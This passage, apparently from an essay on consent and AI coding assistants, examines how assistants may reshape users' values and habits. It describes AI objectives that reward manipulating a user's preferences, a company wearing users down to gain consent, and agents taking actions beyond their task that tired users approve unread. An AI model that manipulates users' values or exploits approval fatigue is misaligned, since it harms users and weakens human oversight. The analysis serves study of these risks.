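- voluntariness: she decides freely;
- competence: she is able to understand and decide.

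The relevant information is what a reasonable patient needs to choose among the alternatives, which is much less than everything the doctor knows.

Beauchamp and Faden think this list is useful but doesn't explain what consent is. A patient who stays silent after her doctor explains an operation hasn't consented to it, however good the explanation was. Many doctors seem to overlook this. In a 1982 American survey that asked doctors what informed consent meant, only 26% mentioned the patient's permission or agreement.

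According to Beauchamp and Faden, someone consents in the full sense when she intentionally authorises another person to do something, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from other people's control. Merely going along with a proposal isn't enough. Faden and Beauchamp's earlier book, *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), also treats intention, understanding and freedom from control as conditions of autonomous action.

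Hospitals and courts also use the term in a weaker sense, to mean any approval that satisfies their rules. A fifteen-year-old may understand a treatment and authorise it, but be too young for her consent to count legally. An adult may sign a valid form without reading it.

This distinction is useful for the fatigue case because a permission prompt is a request for consent. When the tired programmer clicks yes to dismiss the prompt, the software's rules allow the agent to proceed. But she hasn't authorised the action in the full sense, since she doesn't know what it is.

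### Terms of service, settings and employers

Suppose a programmer installs an assistant and accepts its terms of service without reading them. She is competent and nobody forced her, so the conditions in doubt are disclosure and understanding. Longer terms may not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that a form covering every serious risk can become too long for people to understand. Some philosophers think consent is still valid if the person had a fair opportunity to understand what she was agreeing to. That is plausible for the refund policy, which she could have looked up. But if the terms don't mention changes to how users work, even a user who reads every line hasn't agreed to them.

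The company could decide how much to tell her by using one of the three standards courts have applied to doctors: what the profession customarily discloses, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what this particular patient would want to know. The first standard would require little of software makers if few of them disclose such effects. A reasonable user would probably want to know whether the assistant selects suggestions by how likely she is to accept them. A student preparing for an exam would also want to know whether people who use the assistant get worse at finding errors.

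With an opt-in setting, users consent to one specific thing, and silence counts as refusal. Under GitHub's 2026 policy, silence counts as consent, and GitHub trains on individual subscribers' interactions unless they opt out. Defenders of opt-out rules sometimes appeal to presumed consent, as they do for organ donation, but critics call this a fiction. Silence can express consent where convention gives it that meaning, as when a patient sees a needle and holds out her arm, but a subscriber who never opened the settings page hasn't expressed anything.

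Opting in to a setting is good evidence of consent only if the label describes what the setting does. A user who turns on "smarter suggestions" has little idea what she is agreeing to. If the label is "show me unfamiliar ways of writing code, with a reason, up to three times a day", she knows roughly how the assistant will try to change her, and she can turn it off when she has had enough.

When an employer installs the assistant for its staff, their consent may not be voluntary. Only the employer has accepted the terms. If the programmer's manager asks her to sign a consent form, she may worry that refusing would hurt her prospects. Medical ethicists discuss a similar case in which a doctor asks her own patient to join a study, and the patient fears that his care will suffer if he declines. They often doubt that such consent is voluntary, even if the doctor never hinted that his care would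 suffer, because she has so much power over him.

This doesn't mean the employer is coercing anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think that coercion requires a threat to make the person seriously worse off if she refuses, compared with either her present position or the one she is entitled to. Employers may normally choose their staff's tools, and requiring a reasonable one doesn't fit that definition. The employment relationship gives the employer the right to install the assistant, so the employer doesn't need an employee's signature and shouldn't present one she couldn't refuse to give as proof that she agreed.

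An employee takes her working habits with her when she leaves. If a junior programmer spends three years with an assistant and never learns to find errors, she will lack that skill in her next job, where her old employer has no authority. The employer therefore owes her some protection that doesn't depend on consent, such as telling her about the risk and giving her time to practise without the tool.

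### Learning without agreeing

Consent can't be necessary for every acceptable influence. A programmer who works beside a colleague for a year will pick up some of his idioms, though she never agreed to be influenced. Taking the job can't count as consent to everything that follows from it, because then installing an assistant would count as consent to everything the assistant does, including the timing of doubtful code in the steering case.

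Medicine doesn't always require full consent either. A busy nurse doesn't have to explain the tiny risks of a clean needle to a patient who doesn't know about them. Governments also change traffic rules without asking each driver, even though those rules affect how many people die on the roads.

Consent is also not sufficient, because manipulation can produce it. Suppose a company wants users to let its agent act without asking. It offers the setting right after thirty trivial approval requests, and mentions the time saved but not the errors missed. A programmer who says yes has consented, but the company got her consent by wearing her down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines the validity of consent, though they disagree about which influences are manipulative. The consent criterion therefore can't replace a theory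 of manipulation, because we need one to decide which consent is valid.

Consent can still make a difference. A programmer who suspects that she has stopped reading her assistant's suggestions might ask it to plant one harmless error in them each day and tell her each evening whether she caught it. This is an exercise because she asked for it, but an assistant that did it without her request would be deceiving her and wasting her time.

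### When consent matters most

A defender of the criterion can reply that consent matters more for some influences than for others. In medicine, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, strict consent procedures tend to be necessary when a treatment is risky, has a large impact or involves controversial values, and when the doctor has a conflict of interest and little supervision. For working habits, consent plausibly matters most when the influence is deliberate, lasting or hard to notice.

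If an influence is deliberate, somebody could have asked for the user's consent. A company that tests which timing gets the most suggestions accepted has a plan it could disclose, whereas a colleague who happens to like an idiom does not. If the influence is lasting, the user can't undo it just by closing the program. And if it is hard to notice, she can't refuse it while it is happening, so asking her beforehand may be the only way to give her a say.

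Teaching is a deliberate influence with lasting effects, and teachers don't ask permission for each new idea. But students can usually see this influence, and adult students have enrolled to learn.

This reply handles the programmer's four cases fairly well. In the idiom and earned-trust cases, she judges the change for herself as it happens, so nobody needs to ask her beforehand. In the fatigue case, the company didn't intend the change, but once it has data showing that users approve almost everything, it becomes responsible for deciding whether to warn them, redesign the prompts or carry on as before.

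The steering case is a problem for the reply. The influence is very hard to notice, so consent seems especially important, but nobody can ask a user to agree to an effect that nobody has discovered. Medicine offers a partial answer, because patients can validly agree to try a new drug while research is at an early stage and its side effects are unknown. Similarly, a company could say that it doesn't yet know how its assistant will affect people's checking over several years, though that would be honest only if the company were trying to find out.

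Even informed users may be unable to protect themselves through consent. In research on anonymised health records, the main risk is a security breach, which few patients can assess, so good security protects them better than a consent form does. Similarly, in the steering case, an auditor who can compare errors with the time of day could protect users better than another consent box would.

### Agreeing to what one can't yet appreciate

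Consent given in advance has a further problem when the influence will change what a person values. The philosopher L. A. Paul writes about transformative experiences, which teach people something they couldn't have learned otherwise and alter their central preferences. Her main example is becoming a parent. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, she argues that it isn't rational to choose either to have a child or to remain childless by imagining what parenthood would be like for you, since someone who has never had a child can't know that.

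Starting to use a programming assistant is much less dramatic than becoming a parent, and many philosophers doubt that even parenthood is so hard to imagine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several of their replies. Someone who raised a much younger sibling knows something about being a parent, and someone who has eaten red and green grapes can make a good guess about a yellow one. A programmer can draw on her experience with other tools and ask colleagues who already use the assistant, so she usually knows enough to agree to try it.

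She may be unable to imagine where a long series of small changes will lead. The same encyclopedia entry gives love as an example. Smiling at an acquaintance or having coffee or dinner with them doesn't transform anyone, but after several decades together a person may have changed in ways she could never have pictured. Similarly, accepting one line of code is trivial, but after five years a programmer might think of her job as reviewing code and no longer enjoy writing it. On the first day she could have understood "you may stop enjoying this", but perhaps not what it would be like to be content with that.

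Agnes Callard has a more hopeful view of such changes. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, she calls people who try to grasp a value that is new to them "aspirants". Someone who takes up wine tasting, for example, can't yet taste what a connoisseur tastes, but hopes to. Callard says such a person acts on proleptic reasons, which are provisional reasons directed at something good that the person grasps only dimly.

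A programmer could have a proleptic reason to change her taste in code. Suppose she finds short forms cryptic, but notices that colleagues she respects find them elegant. She sets her assistant to suggest them for a month because she suspects she is missing something. She can't fully appreciate the result in advance, but she understands the process and has a reason to begin it.

One objection is that a new value can't be the person's own achievement. As Callard (2018) explains in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, if the new value is continuous with her old ones, she doesn't seem to have changed, and if it isn't, her old values can't have guided her to it. Proleptic reasons are meant to answer this objection. The programmer's dim sense of elegance, for example, guides her at first and becomes clearer as she works.

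Advance consent of this kind covers only changes in which the user takes part. In the steering case, the programmer isn't working towards anything when the assistant offers her doubtful code at five o'clock. In the fatigue case, hardly anyone aspires to become someone who approves commands without reading them.

### Approval from someone who has changed

We might ask people whether they approve of a change after it has happened, since they know more about it then. Thaler and Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as judged by themselves. But Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that this test gives no single answer for life-changing choices, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. If one programmer adopts an assistant, her twin refuses it, and both are content five years later, we can't tell from their contentment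 which choice a company should have encouraged.

*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) describes a man who slightly prefers to remain childless. If the government nudged him into adopting, he would come to love the child and be glad of the nudge. The nudge would meet the consent criterion, even though its justification would depend on values that the nudge itself had given him.

Asking both before and after the nudge does not fix the criterion, as a second case from Pettigrew shows. The man values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If he adopts, those values fall to 12 and 8. He prefers parenthood both before and after, so he would approve of the nudge each time. Yet it leads him to a life he values at only 12, when without it he would have kept valuing a childless life at 120.

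Pettigrew's solution is to combine the values a person has at different times. If the man gives three quarters of the weight to his present values and one quarter to his later ones, parenthood scores

¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99.

This is less than 120, so the nudge is not legitimate, which seems right. The method gives a more surprising answer in the first case. The man in that case values a childless life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 once he had adopted. With the same weights, parenthood scores 38 and a childless life 12, so Pettigrew concludes that the government may nudge him after all.

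The man's later values are so strong that, with these numbers, they override his present preference if they get more than about 3% of the weight. If an influence produced intense enough approval, that approval could therefore outweigh almost any objection a person had beforehand. Pettigrew lets people give little weight to a future self they find alien, and none to one they find morally abhorrent, but he thinks they should normally give every other self at least some. Paul also objects that the method treats a person's future selves like other people, and that we may have no common scale for comparing their values.

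### Choosing when to ask

A company can ask users whether they consent to a change before it happens, repeatedly while it is happening, or afterward. Or it can act on what it thinks they would say if asked.

| Kind of consent | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advance | The influence hasn't yet affected her judgement | She may be unable to appreciate the result |
| Continuing | She can stop or change course | Each small change may affect her next decision |
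| Retrospective | She knows what the result is like | The influence may have produced her approval |
| Hypothetical | It is available when nobody can ask her | Somebody else has to decide what she would say |

Hypothetical consent is reasonable in an emergency, when doctors treat an unconscious patient because most people in her position would agree. It is less convincing when a software company relies on it, because the company could have asked. Pettigrew points out that a company needs a view about which ways of thinking are irrational before it can claim that users would approve if they thought clearly and had all the facts. Suppose a programmer would rather go home at six than read every line of suggested code. She may be impatient, or she may have sensible priorities, and a company that wants her to accept more suggestions benefits from calling her priorities sensible.

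Advance consent can also conflict with what a person wants now. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If it refuses, it overrides what she wants now, but if it complies, her earlier instruction achieved nothing. A short delay before the order goes through might be a fair compromise, since she could still have the meal but would have time to remember why she gave the instruction.

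For most working habits, continuing consent seems best, because people can usually reverse the changes if they catch them early. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit recommends approaching big decisions in small, reversible steps, as couples do when they live together before marrying. A programmer could use an assistant for a month and then spend a week without it. But small steps can still add up to a change she would have refused if someone had described it at the start. She could guard against this by writing down on the first day how carefully she wants to check the assistant's code, then rereading the note after each trial.

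### A model in which preferences change

A company that trains an assistant has to decide whether to train it on the user's judgement before the assistant influences them, their judgement afterwards, or some combination of the two. Carroll and colleagues show that this decision is difficult even if the company knows exactly what the user would want at every stage.

The analysis starts from the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of a system that acts one step at a time. The model has a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score. The usual version has one reward function that never changes.

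Carroll and colleagues' version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩.

S is the set of world states and A is the set of actions. Θ is the set of cognitive states the user could be in, and each cognitive state θ includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. T gives the probability of the next world state and the user's next cognitive state, so an action can change her as well as her code. R_θ is her reward function in cognitive state θ, so she may score the same step differently at different times.

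In a simple example, an assistant will help a careful user with ten tasks. She values a suggestion at 6 if she has checked it and at 2 if she hasn't. The assistant can leave her as she is or change her into someone who doesn't check. After the change, she would value an unchecked suggestion at 9 but a checked one at only 3, because she would find checking tedious. For simplicity, the example assumes that the change is complete before the first task.

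| | Total by her first values | Total by her later values |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | 10 × 6 = 60 | 10 × 3 = 30 |
| Change her | 10 × 2 = 20 | 10 × 9 = 90 |

The assistant should leave her alone according to her first values, but change her according to her later ones. Carroll and colleagues call situations like this normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best under every reward function the user could have. More information about her wouldn't resolve the ambiguity, because the table already contains everything she would say.

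### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could give such a system.

| Objective | Values that score each task | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's values at the time | Change her |
| Final reward | Her values at the end | Change her |
| Initial reward | Her values at the start | Leave her alone |
| Natural shifts reward | The values she would have had without the system | Leave her alone, if she would have stayed careful |
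| Constrained real-time reward | Her values at the time, but the system may not alter how they develop | Leave her alone |
| Myopic reward | Her present values, for the current task only | Depends on when the change takes effect |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | Every set of values she could come to have | Leave her alone |

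Real-time reward favours changing people whenever the change raises the total score in the long run, even though it sounds fair because the person living through each moment gets to judge it. Recommender systems that learn from clicks use something close to it. Suppose we put the transition back into the example, so that the user judges the first unchecked suggestion by her old values. Changing her then scores 2 on the first task and 9 on each later task, while leaving her unchanged scores 6 on every task. Changing her is behind after two tasks, by 11 to 12, but ahead after three, by 20 to 18. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases with one possible, irreversible change. A system that plans far enough ahead will change the user if her average score after the change is high enough.

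Final reward is based on the assumption that people judge best in hindsight. It permits even more influence, because none of the user's earlier objections count. According to Carroll and colleagues, the standard method of training chatbots resembles final reward, since people compare answers after reading them, when a flattering answer may already have affected their judgement.

Scoring an assistant by the user's initial values seems to remove its incentive to change them, since no change in her can raise the score. But it also means she can't benefit from changing her mind. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of Charlie, who approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

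A person's initial values can even favour changing them into someone who rejects those values. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but living as a poet would make him hate it. An assistant that followed his initial values would push him to become a poet and to remain one even while he was miserable.

A myopic system considers only the current task, so it can't plan to change anyone over many tasks. If the careful user judges the first unchecked suggestion by her old values, the suggestion scores 2 against 6 and the system doesn't change her. If her values change before she judges it, the suggestion scores 9 and the system changes her. Some harmful influences also bring an immediate reward. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, and a myopic system ignores that later loss. Ignoring the future also makes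 a system less useful, for example as a tutor.

Under the constrained objective, the system may not influence how the user's values develop in any way. This rules out manipulation, but it also rules out teaching her anything that would change what she wants. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, there is then nothing the system can do.

A privileged objective works well if the designer picks the right values, but it doesn't settle which values are right, which was the original question. It also has Derek's problem, because the best action according to the chosen values may lead the user away from them.

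ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. "UD" stands for "unambiguously desirable", meaning that a policy scores at least as high as doing nothing under every set of values the user could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one for which no alternative scores higher under some of these values without scoring lower under others. In the example, changing the user fails because it scores 20 under her first values, while leaving her alone scores 60.

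The consent criterion protects every possible version of the user by letting any of them veto an action, but this includes versions that only manipulation would produce. If a man could be turned into a conspiracy theorist, that version of him might object to accurate news. Carroll and colleagues accept that doing nothing will often be the only policy that passes, and suggest that in those cases designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

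### The same numbers, relabelled

So far, her first values have seemed like the right ones to follow. Now suppose the numbers describe the idiom case. The programmer values a familiar loop at 6 and the one-line form, which she finds hard to read, at 2. If the assistant teaches her how the one-line form works, she will value it at 9 and the loop at 3, because loops will then look clumsy to her.

Leaving her with her loops still scores 60. Teaching her scores 20 by her first values and 90 by her later ones. An assistant that judged by her first values would never teach her the one-line form, and ParetoUD would also forbid teaching it. Final reward would allow the teaching, but for the same reason that it allowed the assistant to make her careless.

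Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone may not determine which objective is correct. They show that changing the story, without changing any of the numbers, can make an influence that looked sinister seem desirable. The two stories differ in facts that the model omits, such as whether the programmer had reasons she could judge and whether she could have gone back.

Some of these facts concern her beliefs. The model combines beliefs and preferences in θ, so a mistaken estimate of quality looks the same as a genuine taste. In the first story, she may value unchecked code at 9 only because she doesn't know how many errors it contains. In the second, she valued the one-line form at 2 partly because she didn't understand it. If we corrected her beliefs, the 9 would probably fall and the 2 would probably rise. That would distinguish the two cases, but it wouldn't help with a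 pure change of taste, such as coming to prefer a brisker tone in emails.

### Preferences as they would have developed anyway

The natural shifts objective tries to avoid both manipulation and stagnation. People's values change even without an AI system, so the designer estimates how this user's values would have developed if the system had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues call this the natural reward evolution. The system then scores each task by the values she would have had at that point, weighted by their probability:

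Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | no action by the system) × R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

In the checking example, the programmer would have stayed careful without the assistant, so making her careless scores 20 and leaving her alone scores 60. The score excludes any approval the assistant could produce, so the assistant gains nothing by producing it.

The cost appears in the idiom example. Suppose her colleagues would have taught her the one-line form anyway after five tasks. The first five tasks then count by her old values and the last five by her new ones:

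- using the one-line form throughout scores 5 × 2 + 5 × 9 = 55;
- using loops throughout scores 5 × 6 + 5 × 3 = 45;
- using loops for five tasks and then the one-line form scores 5 × 6 + 5 × 9 = 75.

Under this objective, the best policy is to wait for her colleagues to teach her the new form. If she works alone and would never have learned it otherwise, every task is judged by her old values, so the assistant should never teach it to her. The objective therefore gives up most of the benefit of teaching for people who have nobody else to learn from.

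Natural development isn't always good, either. A programmer under constant deadlines might have stopped checking without an assistant's influence, and her carelessness would then become the objective's standard. Derek's ambition to be a poet also developed naturally, and an assistant using this objective could still lead him into a life he would hate.

It is also unclear whether "without the system" means with no assistant, an older one or a competitor's. If her colleagues all use assistants, the idioms she would have learned from them may also have come from assistants. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice. A company could get a rough estimate by switching off some features for a random group of users and tracking how their habits develop, but this would give an average for the group, not how one programmer's habits would have developed.

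Consent could reduce the loss to learners. An assistant could follow the natural path by default and go beyond it when the user asks, as the programmer does when she requests a month of unfamiliar idioms. Carroll and colleagues' model can't represent that request directly, because its reward functions score what happens at each step, not changes in the person's values. They suggest extending the model to include people's preferences about how their values change. It could then represent the programmer as welcoming the lesson that changes her taste in loops and rejecting the influence that makes her careless, even though both have the same scores.

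## Accepting more: earned trust or less checking

To apply any of these criteria to a real user, we have to know why she now accepts more of an assistant's suggestions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Let the Agent Do It?* that research on automation distinguishes appropriate reliance from misuse (roughly, relying on a machine too much) and disuse (roughly, relying on it too little). A user's reliance on an AI assistant is justified if it matches how reliable the assistant is on that task. She is complacent if she checks less than the risk warrants, and the risk depends on how likely an error is and how much harm it would do.

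Neither definition specifies how often a user should accept suggestions or how long she should spend checking them. A glance may be enough for a change to a button's colour, while ten minutes may be too little for a change to a hospital's dosing software. The same person can rely on an assistant with good reason for one task and be complacent about the next. Good tests also reduce how much reading a given risk warrants, as the acceptance rule implied.

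### Why the acceptance rate misleads

Suppose an assistant makes 200 suggestions, half of them right. A programmer accepts 60 of the 100 right ones and 20 of the 100 wrong ones, so her acceptance rate is 40%. A few months later it has risen to 50%. If she has learned to judge suggestions better, she might now accept 85 right ones and 15 wrong ones. If she is just checking less, she might accept 70 right ones and 30 wrong ones. Her acceptance rate is 50% in both cases, but she accepts twice as many wrong suggestions in the second.

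Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates these two changes. It assumes that right suggestions look better to the programmer on average, but some wrong ones look better than some right ones. If she lowers her acceptance threshold, she accepts more suggestions of both kinds. To accept more right ones and fewer wrong ones, she has to become better at telling them apart.

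The usual measure of that ability is d′ ("d prime"), the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong suggestions make, in standard deviations. If both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

H is the share of right suggestions she accepts, F is the share of wrong ones she accepts, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Her d′ is z(H) − z(F), which starts at z(0.60) − z(0.20) = 0.25 + 0.84, or about 1.1. If she learns to judge better, it rises to 1.04 + 1.04, or about 2.1. If she only checks less, it is 0.52 + 0.52, or about 1.0. In that case she can tell right suggestions from wrong ones almost as well as before, but she accepts both more readily.

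Her acceptance rate could also reach 50% in other ways. She might stop looking at the suggestions and accept half of them at random. Or the assistant might improve, so that 150 of its 200 suggestions are right, while she judges them as before.

| What has changed | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Acceptance rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 40% | 1.1 |
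| She judges better | 85 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 50% | 2.1 |
| She checks less | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 50% | 1.0 |
| She accepts at random | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 50% | 0 |
| The assistant improves | 90 of 150 | 10 of 50 | 50% | 1.1 |

Even from d′, we can't tell whether she is complacent. Suppose the assistant has improved and she also lowers her threshold, so that she accepts 70% of right suggestions and 30% of wrong ones. She now lets through 15 errors, fewer than the 20 she let through at the start. With the old assistant, she would have let through 30 at this lower threshold.

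Whether she should check less also depends on how much time an error takes from her. Suppose a right suggestion saves her one minute and a wrong one loses her three. By accepting 70 right and 30 wrong suggestions instead of 60 and 20, she gains 10 minutes and loses 30, a net loss of 20 minutes over 200 suggestions, or six seconds each. If checking less saves her more than six seconds per suggestion, then checking less is sensible. If a wrong suggestion loses her nine minutes instead, she would have to save more than 24 seconds per suggestion.

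A manager can't work any of this out from a log of acceptances, because the log doesn't record which suggestions were right. Jiang and colleagues compared accepted and rejected suggestions in their logs from 113 developers. They tested features of the suggestion and its immediate setting, such as its length, its similarity to the code above it and the time of day. Only the code editor's version made a notable difference. These features are crude and none measures whether the code was right, but the result gives little support to the idea that a high acceptance rate means good suggestions.

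### Experienced users of Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the best-known usage data on growing trust. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which let the agent act without asking permission, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping, and people with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users.

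Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in auto-approval as a sign that people trust the agent more as they gain experience. In its view, they stop approving every action and instead watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. There is some evidence that the agent earned this trust. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic's later report, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026. Less broken code would be a good reason to check less, but people had also begun to use the agent for other kinds of work, such as data analysis, which could also have lowered the share.

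But users may turn on auto-approval because they are tired of prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports about agents and finds that automatic approval played a part in 80 of them. Some users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Reports like these can't show how common this motive is, but they show that people can give an agent more freedom without trusting it more.

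The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of supervision than it seems. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by saying no, but those who have turned the prompts off have to interrupt it, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more input. When Anthropic classified the reasons for interruptions, it found that 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they already had all the help they needed.

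The figures also compare different groups of people. Users who dislike working with an agent probably give up long before their 750th session, so the most experienced group may have been more trusting from the start. The data covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the report appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. New users started with manual approval by default, and some may not have changed the setting yet. To find out whether experience itself changes people, Anthropic would have to follow the same users from their first session and account for those who leave.

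More recent figures show the same pattern. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about a shell command. Auto mode became the default that month, so later figures will be weaker evidence of what users choose.

### A dangerous command among the prompts

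Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this doesn't prove they are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless. They reject 39% of the agent's plans, perhaps because they check plans more carefully or because plans need changing more often. To know how well users check, we need to know what they do when a command is dangerous.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, though nothing harmful would run if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command, so F was about 86%. If the testers approved ordinary prompts at the same 97% rate as real users, their d′ was only about 0.8.

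About 17% of testers caught the command when it came early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as we would expect in the fatigue case. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the command's position. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Still, Salerno and colleagues describe similar results from a separate experiment. The 113 people who supervised a simulated day of agent actions explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task.

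In surveys, developers' descriptions of their own checking also suggest complacency. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference could easily be due to chance. So a developer who carefully reviews an agent's code may still approve the commands it runs while writing that code without reviewing them closely.

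Developers didn't check more where the risk was higher. The 65 who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than the others, for six of the seven kinds of action. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also more likely to approve actions this way (70%, compared with 43% of those who knew of none). Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more freedom made up for it with other safeguards, such as restricting the agent's access. These are self-reports from a single survey, so they can't show that anyone's checking declined. But they suggest that many developers don't match their checking to the risk, which is closer to the definition of complacency than a high approval rate is.

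Trust and tiredness can also both lead the same person to accept more. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that how closely people checked an agent depended on trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action. They recommend against permission systems treating repeated approval as a stable preference. If an agent stopped asking about file deletions because its user had approved the last twenty, it might be acting on her judgement or on her fatigue.

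### Reviewing code that agents write

Programmers on a shared project usually submit changes as pull requests, which a colleague reviews before the project adopts them. AI agents now submit many of these requests. Public projects keep a record of each review, so researchers can follow the same reviewers over time.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents over about seven months in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Between the first and last tenths of people's reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything.

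Because this design compares people with their own past, it avoids the main selection problem in Anthropic's usage data. But it can't show whether the agents' code improved, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if it had. They still think habit explains the results better than well-founded trust, because a reviewer who had only gained trust would approve more but inspect the code as closely as before. That assumption is doubtful, since a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent can sensibly inspect its code less closely, and one who finds fewer faults will write fewer comments even if she reads every line.

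A follow-up with the same lead author makes a decline in care look less certain. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) analysed 10,104 comments by the same reviewers. The reviewers left fewer comments over time, but the comments averaged about 17.5 words at both the beginning and the end, and they became no vaguer.

A comparison group helps separate the effect of agents from other changes. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) studied 669 developers in 103 projects before and after they adopted agents, along with 228 developers from projects without agent activity. It used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among adopters. For example, if approvals rose by eight points among adopters and seven in the comparison group, the estimated effect of agents would be one point.

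The adopters' reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did the comparison group's. Awan therefore attributes the change to wider trends in software development. There was no sign that the adopters had become lazier. They wrote 76.8% more text to describe their pull requests and did somewhat more testing, and the effort they put into coding stayed stable.

This is stronger evidence about cause than a before-and-after comparison, but it depends on the assumption that the two groups would have changed in the same way without agents. Developers in the comparison group, whose projects had no agent activity, may still have used chat assistants or code completion. If they did, AI could still be part of the wider trend. The study gives reason to doubt that adopting agents made these developers less careful reviewers, but it doesn't show that reviews are as thorough as they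 used to be.

Reviewers may be checking less partly because there is more code to review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. The share of pull requests that anyone reviewed fell, whether or not they showed signs of AI use. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median amount of code from regular contributors rose by 183%. A reviewer with nearly three times as much code to review has less time for each change, whoever wrote it. By increasing the volume of code, an assistant could therefore reduce the checking of human-written code too, even if nobody's trust in AI changed.

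Reviewers also seem to choose which changes to skip. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that accept some pull requests without review. Among agents' pull requests, 69% of those for tests went in unreviewed, compared with 41% of those that only reorganised code and 25% of bug fixes. For human-written pull requests, the share varied only between 8% and 14% across types of change. Skipping review where an error would do less harm is not complacency. Skipping it for tests is questionable, though, because developers often rely on tests to justify reading the rest of the code less closely.

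### Planted mistakes in a programming class

Only Anthropic's test compared people's decisions with a known right answer, and it concerned commands. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) did something similar for code suggestions in *To Tab or Not to Tab*. They built Clover, a completion tool that suggests one line at a time and occasionally plants a line that doesn't suit what the programmer is trying to do. For example, it may suggest subtracting one from a counter that should go up. Students who accept a planted line fail an attention check. In a university programming class, 55 students used Clover for up to an hour on a single problem, without knowing about the planted lines.

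Students who pressed Tab to accept suggestions more often tended to fail more attention checks, with a correlation of 0.73. Those who took longer to respond to suggestions tended to fail fewer, but this correlation was weaker, at −0.26.

The correlation is strong partly because failing a check means accepting a suggestion. Suppose two students are equally good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, each with a d′ of 1.1. One accepts 60% of the right suggestions and 20% of the planted ones. The other has a lower threshold and accepts 90% of the right ones, so she also accepts about 57% of the planted ones and fails nearly three times as many checks. A class of such students would produce a strong correlation even if they differed only in their thresholds.

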